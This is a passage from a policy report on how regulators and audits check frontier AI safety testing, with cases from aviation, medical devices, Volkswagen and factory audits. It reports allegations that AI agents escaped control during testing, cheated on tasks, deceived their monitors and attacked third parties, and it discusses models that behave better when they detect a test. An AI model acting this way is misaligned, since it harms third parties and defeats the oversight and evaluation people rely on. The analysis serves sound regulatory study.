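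The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research, and the companies could argue that testing before release is research. But the same sources say in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during that research.

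### False statements and whistleblowers

American state officials can't order a new test under laws like SB 53. Their best tool against Heron is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which all three state laws include. Heron could say its model did score 30 percent on one run, but its own logs show three scores of 44 percent or more, so it would have trouble claiming the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

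The ban on misleading statements punishes developers for concealing what they know, but does little to make them find out more. Suppose a third developer ran the virology test only once, without a search tool, and also reported 30 percent. Its testing was worse than Heron's, but it is much less likely to have made a misleading statement because it has no higher scores to hide. In Europe, the AI Office could object to the lack of effort itself under the Code's rule on elicitation.

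Officials also need to know which records to ask for, and employees can tell them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against workers who report safety risks. Large developers must also tell employees about their rights, set up an anonymous way to report concerns and keep whistleblowers informed of progress (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). Whistleblowers who win a case against their employer can recover legal fees, according to the National Law Review.

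The European Commission also runs a secure whistleblower channel and another channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. If a Heron engineer reported "the three runs on 14 April", the AI Office could name those runs in its next request, and Heron could no longer omit them by interpreting the request narrowly. Receiving a tip takes the regulator almost no effort, but it can't count on getting one because the engineer would be risking a career.

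### Subpoenas and California's suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (2026) reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC can compel both records and interviews, but such investigations can take years, as Myrow (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

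California moved faster. In September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Much of the case compares OpenAI's promises with what later happened. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's list of models that cheated on tasks,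 deceived their monitors and attacked third parties.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own count, not a list of 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the allegations.

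The suit has two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither is for a breach of SB 53, the state's law for frontier developers. A likely reason is that SB 53's rule on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices of any kind, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the Hugging Face break-in could have caused $1 billion in damage.

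The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the subpoenas. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. If Bonta is right, a determined company can slow down even an investigation backed by subpoenas. A lawsuit gives him a stronger tool, because the court can order OpenAI to disclose evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened, but Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent it. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

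### Tests by government bodies

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to determine what the developer knew. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British testing institutes, don't depend on developers' fees, but no American or British statute requires developers to give them access. They therefore share some of private evaluators' reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The AI Office doesn't have this problem when it seeks access under Article 92, because a developer that refuses risks a fine.

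Government tests can also find dangerous behaviour, as UK AISI's did with Mythos 5 in July. However, a model may detect a government test as easily as any other, and officials may have as little time as other testers. A finding that a model is dangerous is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is safe, and officials should be wary of letting a developer present a brief government test as proof that its model is safe.

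### What a breach could cost

The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. If Heron had annual revenue of €10 billion, the EU could fine it up to €300 million. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of that revenue, if Heron fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk or breaks its own framework. Heron might save more than $1 million by skipping a month of testing.

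Bonta's suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total could be trivial or enormous depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, each would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order to change its operations might improve OpenAI's testing more than a fine would, since it could specify what the company has to do.

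### Judgements that nobody publishes

By early December 2026, no regulator in Europe or the United States had published a decision on whether a particular safety test of a frontier model was good enough. Any views officials have on test quality remain almost entirely private. Developers send their frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential system, and the compliance dialogues are also private. California's attorney general has publicly made detailed accusations about how safely OpenAI ran its tests and how honestly it described them, but not about whether those tests could reveal a dangerous ability.

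This secrecy protects trade secrets and hazardous details, but it makes the regulators hard to judge. If the AI Office privately told Heron to repeat its virology test with a search tool, Corvid wouldn't learn what the Office expects, and the public wouldn't know that the first test had been inadequate. Outsiders couldn't tell a strict regulator from one that accepts whatever companies submit. A fine would probably change this, because the company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, and the judges would have to explain publicly what the law requires of a test.

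## Why might a legal requirement produce paperwork instead of safety?

No regulator has yet explained publicly what counts as an adequate safety test, so each developer must work out how much the law requires. American employers had a similar problem after 1964, when the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Much of the theory about box-ticking comes from studies of how they responded.

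### Compliance in form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992) describes how employers responded to the law. They created new offices and positions to deal with it, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) explains. Edelman expected this response where a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. If one employer's arrangement survived a legal challenge, others copied it. Scholars call the result *symbolic compliance*, meaning a visible structure that shows attention to the law, whether or not it serves the law's purpose.

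This can happen without bad faith. In another study, Edelman and her colleagues examined personnel officers who handled discrimination complaints. According to a summary in the journal's *From the Editor*, the officers believed they were resolving complaints fairly, but the process often achieved smooth relations with employees instead of equal opportunity.

In a 1999 paper, Edelman and two co-authors found that employers treated grievance procedures as protection against liability, whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Some judges came to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, so employers had helped set the standard that courts applied to them. Other judges held employers liable even when they had a procedure.

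The state AI laws have all three of Edelman's features. Their key terms are loose, they mostly regulate documents, and California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU's rules are just as procedural, but its fines are much larger. Developers could also easily copy each other's documents. Suppose Corvid's framework covers biological risk with one sentence about "suitable benchmarks" and no attorney general objects. Heron's lawyers can then use the same sentence, and after a few years an auditor who looks up industry best practice will find it everywhere. A fixed list of topics makes copying easier, because a template with ten headings fits every developer. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes the related argument that safety evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

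Edelman's theory explains why organisations build such structures, but it doesn't show that they are useless. According to a later grant summary for Edelman's research, there were few clues about whether the structures led employees to assert their rights.

### Why a developer might promise less

Lawmakers have a good reason to let developers write their own plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A regulator can require a technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as a limit on smoke. It can also require each firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them, which is called *management-based regulation*. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the third kind where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to suit them all.

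Frontier AI fits that description well. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn much from results, and a testing method written into a statute could be obsolete within months. The developer also knows its models better than any official does.

The firm that knows most about a hazard may also have the most to gain by keeping quiet about it. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a small calculation, which can be applied to Corvid. Suppose Corvid is considering a $50,000 study of how its models behave when they run unattended. The study has a 10 percent chance of leading to an improvement worth $1 million to the company, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and Corvid pays for it.

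Now suppose that the law makes Corvid act on whatever it learns, and that there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that would cost $2 million to fix, with all the benefit going to the public. The expected value before the cost of the study becomes:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

After paying for the study, Corvid expects to lose $150,000. It now has a reason not to look.

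A penalty for skipping the study can restore the incentive only if the expected penalty exceeds $150,000. With a $1 million fine, officials would need more than a 15 percent chance of catching and punishing the omission. Under the state laws, Corvid would generally face no fine for skipping a study that its framework never promised.

The calculation leaves out some of Corvid's reasons to look for hazards. An undiscovered hazard could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and many people at Corvid would presumably hate to cause a disaster. But Coglianese and Lazer think that private and public interests usually overlap too little for a firm to plan well and carry out its plan on its own, so officials have to check both the plan and whether the firm follows it. If officials can't judge the planning, they should expect plans that keep the firm's costs down.

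Josephine Schwab finds this weakness in New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. A developer breaks the law if it breaks its own framework, so the framework with the least legal risk is one that promises little. Schwab adds that the Act only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so it can comply by using either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". Schwab is right about the legal duty, but if the developer names its assessors, readers of its transparency report may be able to tell which kind it used.

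Vague wording can make a safety commitment hard to enforce, as a dispute about Google shows. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later added that it had done further safety tests. Google may have tested the update thoroughly, but if it hadn't, an official would have struggled to prove a breach because the framework doesn't define "meaningful" or "material".

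### Doubts that nobody writes down

A legal duty can also make people more careful about what they put in writing. Suppose one of Corvid's virologists writes in an email that the 300 questions miss the hardest step in growing a virus. If Corvid 4 later helps someone with that step, the email is evidence that the company knew about the gap, so a cautious lawyer might ask the virologist to raise such concerns by phone instead.

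Coglianese and Lazer noticed the same difficulty with environmental audits, which officials could use against the firms that had commissioned them. Governments tried to reassure firms that they would generally not do this. AI developers have had no such reassurance. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents, which might lead another developer to conclude that it is safer not to keep count.

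A company can also record a bad result and then keep it from having any effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues blame the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture of rejecting bad news, so fear of liability is not the only reason a company might bury a finding. They see something similar in AI companies that send research on harms through their legal or public relations staff.

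### What is easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1999; first published 1997), Michael Power traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Power argued that these demands exceed what audits can do, and that organisations may change for the worse as they make themselves easier to audit.

An auditor can check the date and signature on Corvid's virology test far more quickly than they can work out whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. If Corvid's managers earn praise for a clean audit, they will take great care over dates and signatures, and may move a good tester to record-keeping. Kroll and colleagues describe much auditing and documentation of AI models as ritual, because nobody has shown that it makes anyone safer.

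*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that the best-known indices of AI governance count laws, strategies and frameworks without measuring whether they work. A country could raise its score on such an index by passing a law that nobody enforces.

Power has since accepted some limits to the argument. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics' complaints that the book focused on Britain, tended to pick cases where the effect had already appeared, and lacked a mechanism. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) had already supplied a mechanism, in which people who produce an audit trail learn to think in its terms and so keep producing it. The same paper concluded that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may support them. The theory therefore describes a way for AI audits to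 go wrong, but it can't be used to predict how many will.

### A floor or a ceiling?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement. He worries that assessors may then find it harder to win the support they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member, also worries that companies may test to reassure the public without sincerely looking for problems, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

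Both could be right, about different companies. Suppose five developers spend 2, 4, 6, 10 and 18 days testing each model, an average of 8, and a law then requires at least 8 days. If only the developers below the minimum change, the average rises to 10.4. If all five move to the minimum, the average stays at 8, but the developer that tested least now does four times as much testing and the one that tested most does less than half as much. Whether the public is safer in that case depends on who builds the most dangerous model. If it is the developer that used to test for 18 days, the law may have done harm. O'Shaughnessy's claim is a judgement from guidelines that CDT wrote for policymakers, and it doesn't come with an estimate of how much the best developers would reduce their testing.

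Competition gives careful developers a reason to want a mandate. Suppose a thorough test costs Corvid $5 million and delays its release by two weeks, during which its rival Heron takes $20 million of Corvid's sales. The total cost to Corvid is $25 million. If the law makes Heron run the same test, Corvid's cost falls to around $5 million, and its directors will find the test much easier to approve. However, this argument only supports a law that sets a common minimum. A law that holds each developer to its own framework leaves Heron free to promise less, and may penalise Corvid for having promised more.

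Mandates can also give safety staff more influence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, and their managers launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object isn't enough, and that an organisation has to agree in advance to treat certain objections as decisive. A framework can be that agreement, and a law can penalise breaking it. If Corvid's framework promises tests by two laboratories, its head of testing can now object that releasing a model before the second laboratory reports is illegal, rather than only unwise.

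Compulsory planning may even pay for itself. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms sometimes miss improvements that would benefit both themselves and the public because they don't expect the search to be worth its cost. A firm that has to search will find some of these improvements.

Even a formulaic report gives outsiders something to check. Without a mandate, Heron could have published nothing about its virology tests, leaving no misleading score for an employee to report or the state to punish. Theories of symbolic compliance give this benefit too little weight. A document that does nothing to improve a test when it is published can still help people expose the test a year later, provided it is specific enough to be proved false.

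### When AI does the paperwork

All of these arguments assume that compliance takes effort, but it may soon take less. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI will do much of the work cheaply. AI could run safety tests, search models for weaknesses, draft transparency reports, turn new rules into company procedures and answer regulators' letters. It would save much less on tasks that need human testers or physical guards, and nothing on a compulsory waiting period.

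The two writers say they disagree about regulating AI in general, but they propose a compromise in which lawmakers pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can handle most of the compliance. In their example, a law against exporting certain models that help people engineer pathogens would start a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds a suitable automated test. The test would have to wrongly clear no more than 1 percent of the models covered, wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the others, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

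O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a rule could take effect too late if dangerous models arrive before the tool that detects them. The risk from a 1 percent error rate also grows with repeated testing. If a developer tested 100 slightly different versions of a dangerous model, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

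Faster paperwork could be very good for safety. If five of Corvid's testers spend their time on forms, AI could free them to test, though Corvid might equally cut five jobs. Faster paperwork would also make it harder for readers to judge developers. Suppose half of all developers are careful. When a thorough-looking report takes a skilled team a month, perhaps 90 percent of the careful developers and 30 percent of the careless ones publish one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees such a report can be 75 percent confident that the developer is careful. If every developer uses AI to produce one in an afternoon, that figure drops to 50 percent, and looking thorough no longer helps the reader tell which developers are careful.

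Readers would then have to rely on evidence that is harder to generate, such as an outside evaluator's own copy of the results. Regulators, too, could use AI to read all of Corvid's logs. That might raise the chance of catching a skipped study well above the 15 percent in the earlier example, if Corvid handed over every log and the AI didn't miss the important ones.

A more troubling suggestion is that companies using approved compliance software could earn favourable treatment, such as fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this treatment to a company that gave the software misleading information, and would want regulators to be confident that the software makes models safer in use. Without that confidence, regulators would accept the software as evidence of compliance without knowing whether it works, as the courts Edelman studied did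 with grievance procedures.

Existing tools are far from deserving such trust. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 free tools that claim to help people work out what the Act requires of them. They wrote six scenarios, including a banned system that reads workers' emotions, a recruitment tool and a provider of a general-purpose model. They then completed eight tools' questionnaires for each scenario, which produced 48 reports.

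The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often didn't establish what the system was or the user's role in relation to it, although the duties depend on both. Advice frequently restated the law without specifying who should do what. The tools were more consistent about risk categories than about duties such as cybersecurity and data governance, which take engineering work. Tao and colleagues warn that people who rely on the tools may get a "false sense of compliance".

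These findings are little evidence for or against O'Keefe and Frazier's prediction. Only two of the 12 tools use AI, and neither was among the eight that produced the reports. The researchers also chose the tools in September 2025. A frontier developer with its own lawyers would be unlikely to rely on a free questionnaire. The study is better evidence for the older point that a tidy report can reassure its owner while leaving out the difficult part.

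### Choices that would test the arguments

Lawmakers have yet to settle several choices, and the two sides predict different results from them. One is *whose standard developers must meet*. If Schwab is right, frameworks will grow vaguer under laws that enforce them, with fewer specific promises, such as a named test with a pass mark. If public scrutiny and pressure from staff are strong enough, the number of such promises will hold steady or rise. Anyone can check this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks. Schwab proposes an independent assessment of whether a framework is adequate, but she concedes that no authoritative standard for that exists. She would have lawmakers require the assessment first and let officials develop the criteria.

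The right level of *detail* is harder to set. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can't enforce vague rules consistently, while very precise rules remove the flexibility that justified letting firms plan for themselves. American food regulators take a middle course by publishing detailed guidance that isn't binding. A firm that chooses another method must show scientifically that it works as well. An AI regulator could do the same for elicitation. Critics of mandates would expect every developer to copy the guidance and stop there, while supporters would expect the weakest tests to improve. Both could happen at once, and a study that reported only the average would not separate the two effects.

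Lawmakers must also decide *whether compliance should protect a developer from lawsuits*. Dean Ball (2025), a fellow at Fathom, proposes that developers who opt in to private certification should be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This could persuade developers to accept closer supervision. American law already reduces the liability of organisations with "effective" internal compliance structures, but Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. If Ball is right, certified developers should find and fix more problems than uncertified ones with similar models, whereas if Krawiec's doubts apply, certification will mostly improve their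 paperwork.

*Protecting candid records* is a narrower and probably safer form of immunity. A state could promise not to use a tester's written doubts against a developer that investigated them promptly. If fear of liability is keeping doubts out of the files, auditors should soon find more of them under this promise. Corvid's lawyers might label every embarrassing document a tester's doubt, so the promise would have to exclude anything the company ignored.

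The last choice is *when officials look*. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* calls for an independent audit against a defined standard before release, with a regulator able to block a model that fails. Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to plan more seriously if officials are involved early, though this takes more staff. Better-funded Canadian regulators approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, but American regulators didn't, apparently because they had too many plants to cover and too little money. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so the number of plans is no great obstacle. It would be harder to find officials who could read Corvid's plan in March and recognise that the virology test needs a search tool.

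## What happened when other industries were made to test and audit?

Aircraft operators, carmakers, medical device makers and accountants have worked for years under rules that require tests, safety documents or audits. Serious failures still occurred with a British military aircraft that had a long written argument that it was safe, a French company's breast implants that had a certificate, and Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed the official test. This section also covers two cases about auditors themselves, which are studies of what makes factory auditors report more violations and the American programme that inspects accountants' work.

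### The Nimrod's safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's armed forces introduced safety cases in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments. For example, Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that its Opus 4 models posed very little risk of sabotage.

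BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, in 2004 and 2005. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case had produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly" wasn't, and had missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". The faults he listed include excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits of process alone, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. He says in *“Piper 25”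 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales) that reorganisation and funding cuts also distracted the ministry in those years.

Assuming that the system is safe is probably the easiest of these faults to repeat with AI. If Corvid asks a consultant to document why Corvid 4 can't help anyone grow a virus, the consultant will collect low scores. The same consultant is more likely to test the model with a search tool if asked how it might help someone do so. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so bringing in an outsider doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask how the system could cause harm.

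Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. One was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of defending a conclusion. He also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The government accepted 80 of the recommendations, 62 of them in full, and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, but it rejected the name "Risk Cases" (UK Military Aviation Authority (2014)). Accepting the recommendations doesn't prove that later safety cases were any better.

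The comparison with AI has a limit. The Nimrod's risks were obvious to any competent engineer who looked for them, because engineers understand fuel and fire. Nobody can yet find the part of Corvid 4's weights that would help a poisoner, so even an honest and concise safety case for an AI model could miss a danger that no one knew how to find.

### A certificate for breast implants

Before a company could sell breast implants in the EU, a *notified body* had to check its design documents and quality system. Notified bodies are organisations that governments designate to assess products, but the manufacturer picks which one to use. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, picked TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

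TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, and it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards.

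Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU court held that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The law had expressly allowed surprise visits, but TÜV Rheinland never made one.

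Requiring auditors to investigate only once they suspect something does little to catch a manufacturer that hides its conduct well. One of the German courts that rejected Schmitt's claim had reasoned that announced visits were enough because there had been no grounds for suspicion, but announced visits are unlikely to raise suspicion about a careful fraudster.

The EU responded before the court ruled. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) advises notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every third year, at unpredictable times, with at least two auditors for at least a day. The auditors should take a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, and test it if necessary. Where visa rules could alert a manufacturer to a visit, notified bodies should hold signed invitations with the dates left blank. They should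 also check whether the amount of approved raw material the manufacturer bought matches the number of products it finished.

An AI auditor could adapt the raw-material check. Suppose one run of Heron's virology test uses $2,000 of computing time. If Heron reports a single run but its bills show $8,000, enough for four runs, the auditor can ask about the other three.

The recommendation was not binding, and the EU may now retreat from routine surprise visits. A December 2025 proposal would make regular audits less frequent and allow unannounced ones only for a specific cause, as Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains. That would reduce costs for honest manufacturers, but it would also restore the weakness that PIP exploited, since TÜV Rheinland had no suspicions that would have justified a surprise visit. Negotiations continue,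 and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the European Union (2026)).

PIP was easier to check than an AI developer in two ways. A laboratory can test whether silicone is the approved kind, but it can't test whether Corvid tried hard enough to bring out its model's abilities. PIP also made the same product for years, so a surprise visit in almost any month might have exposed it. Corvid runs its virology test over a few weeks before a release, so an auditor who arrives unannounced in another month will find only the records.

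### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the manufacturer must certify that its cars meet federal pollution limits (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the fixed procedure of the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure (Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving.

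About 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with the larger engine up to nine times.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because the cars' exhaust was clean during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed the cars' emissions in use and found them much too high (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). Federal and Californian regulators followed up, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. The researchers had no power to demand documents, but they didn't need it because they could measure the exhaust.

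Within a week of its first formal notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. Even so, the agency took time to learn how far the cheating went. In November it accused Volkswagen of using similar software in its larger engines from model year 2014. Seventeen days later, company officials told the EPA that all of Volkswagen's larger American diesels since 2009 had the software.

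Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,300 per car, on top of other multibillion-dollar settlements.

Comparing a model's behaviour before and after release, the AI version of a road test, would be less likely to expose a rare danger. Every Volkswagen polluted on nearly every trip, so testing a few cars was enough to reveal the problem. If Corvid 4 gives dangerous help once in a million conversations, researchers who watched 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Investigators could also look for the software responsible in the Volkswagens, but a model that learned in training to behave better under test contains no such file.

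### What makes factory auditors report more

Clothing, toy and electronics brands require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits, and private auditors check whether they comply. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

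*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what affects the number of violations that auditors report. It used 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. It compared different audits of the same factory and controlled for factors such as the year, the size of the audit team and the number of previous audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

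| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The team is all-female instead of all-male | About 6% more |
| The team is mixed instead of all-male | 7% more |
| The visit is a surprise | About 3% more, but possibly by chance |

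Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose a factory pays an all-male team that includes a returning auditor, and the team's best-trained member has taken five fewer courses than usual. If the effects multiply, as they do in the researchers' model, that team would report about a quarter fewer violations than a better-trained, mixed-gender team with no returning auditor that the brand pays.

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. A graduate degree made no significant difference. This is slightly at odds with the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests a doctorate as one sign that someone is qualified to test a model. Virology requires more academic knowledge than checking a fire exit, but training in how to audit may matter as much as a degree.

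Short and colleagues can't tell exactly why mixed teams reported more. The workers, who were mostly women, may have spoken more openly to female auditors, and the mostly male managers to men. If so, the lesson for AI is to send auditors whom different kinds of staff will talk to. At Corvid that might mean a machine-learning engineer and a virologist.

The 8 percent effect of payment is far smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, where auditors missed or concealed most of the breaches. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little power to replace a strict auditor. Nobody re-checked these factories, so Short and colleagues know only how many violations auditors reported, not how many there were. The company also didn't assign its auditors at random, although it told the researchers it chose them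 mainly by language and availability.

The finding about returning auditors counts slightly against long placements, such as METR's team at Anthropic. But a 4 percent reduction seems small compared with the benefit of knowing how a complicated company works, and replacing one or two team members at a time could avoid some of that reduction.

Surprise was less valuable than the PIP case suggests. A second study, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), used 8,677 pairs of audits to examine whether factories improved from one audit to the next. The average number of violations fell from 7.2 to 5.6. Factories improved by about 23 percent after an announced audit and by 19 percent after a surprise one. Better-trained auditors led to more improvement, but only when the audit was announced.

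Hugill and colleagues think that advance notice signals trust, which makes managers more willing to take advice. Some of the apparent improvement may instead be better concealment, because the study again counted only the violations that auditors reported. The researchers point out that concealment before the first audit would have reduced the measured improvement, since that audit would have recorded fewer violations to begin with. Factories also improved more in countries with a freer press and more campaigning organisations, where bad conditions were more likely to become public.

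A regulator therefore has reason to visit unannounced if it wants to know whether Heron hides test runs. A scheduled visit may do more good if the regulator wants Heron to learn better elicitation, and it is hard to achieve both aims in one visit.

### Inspecting the accountants

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the work of the firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

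Inspectors select most of the audits they review for apparent risk and some at random, and the firm can't influence the choice. They then read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. The most serious finding, known as a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

The share of inspected audits with this deficiency has changed considerably at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the last figure comes from its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

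| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms did worse. More than 20 years after Congress set up the inspections, 46 percent of the audits that inspectors opened across all firms in 2023 still lacked the evidence they needed, as did 39 percent in 2024.

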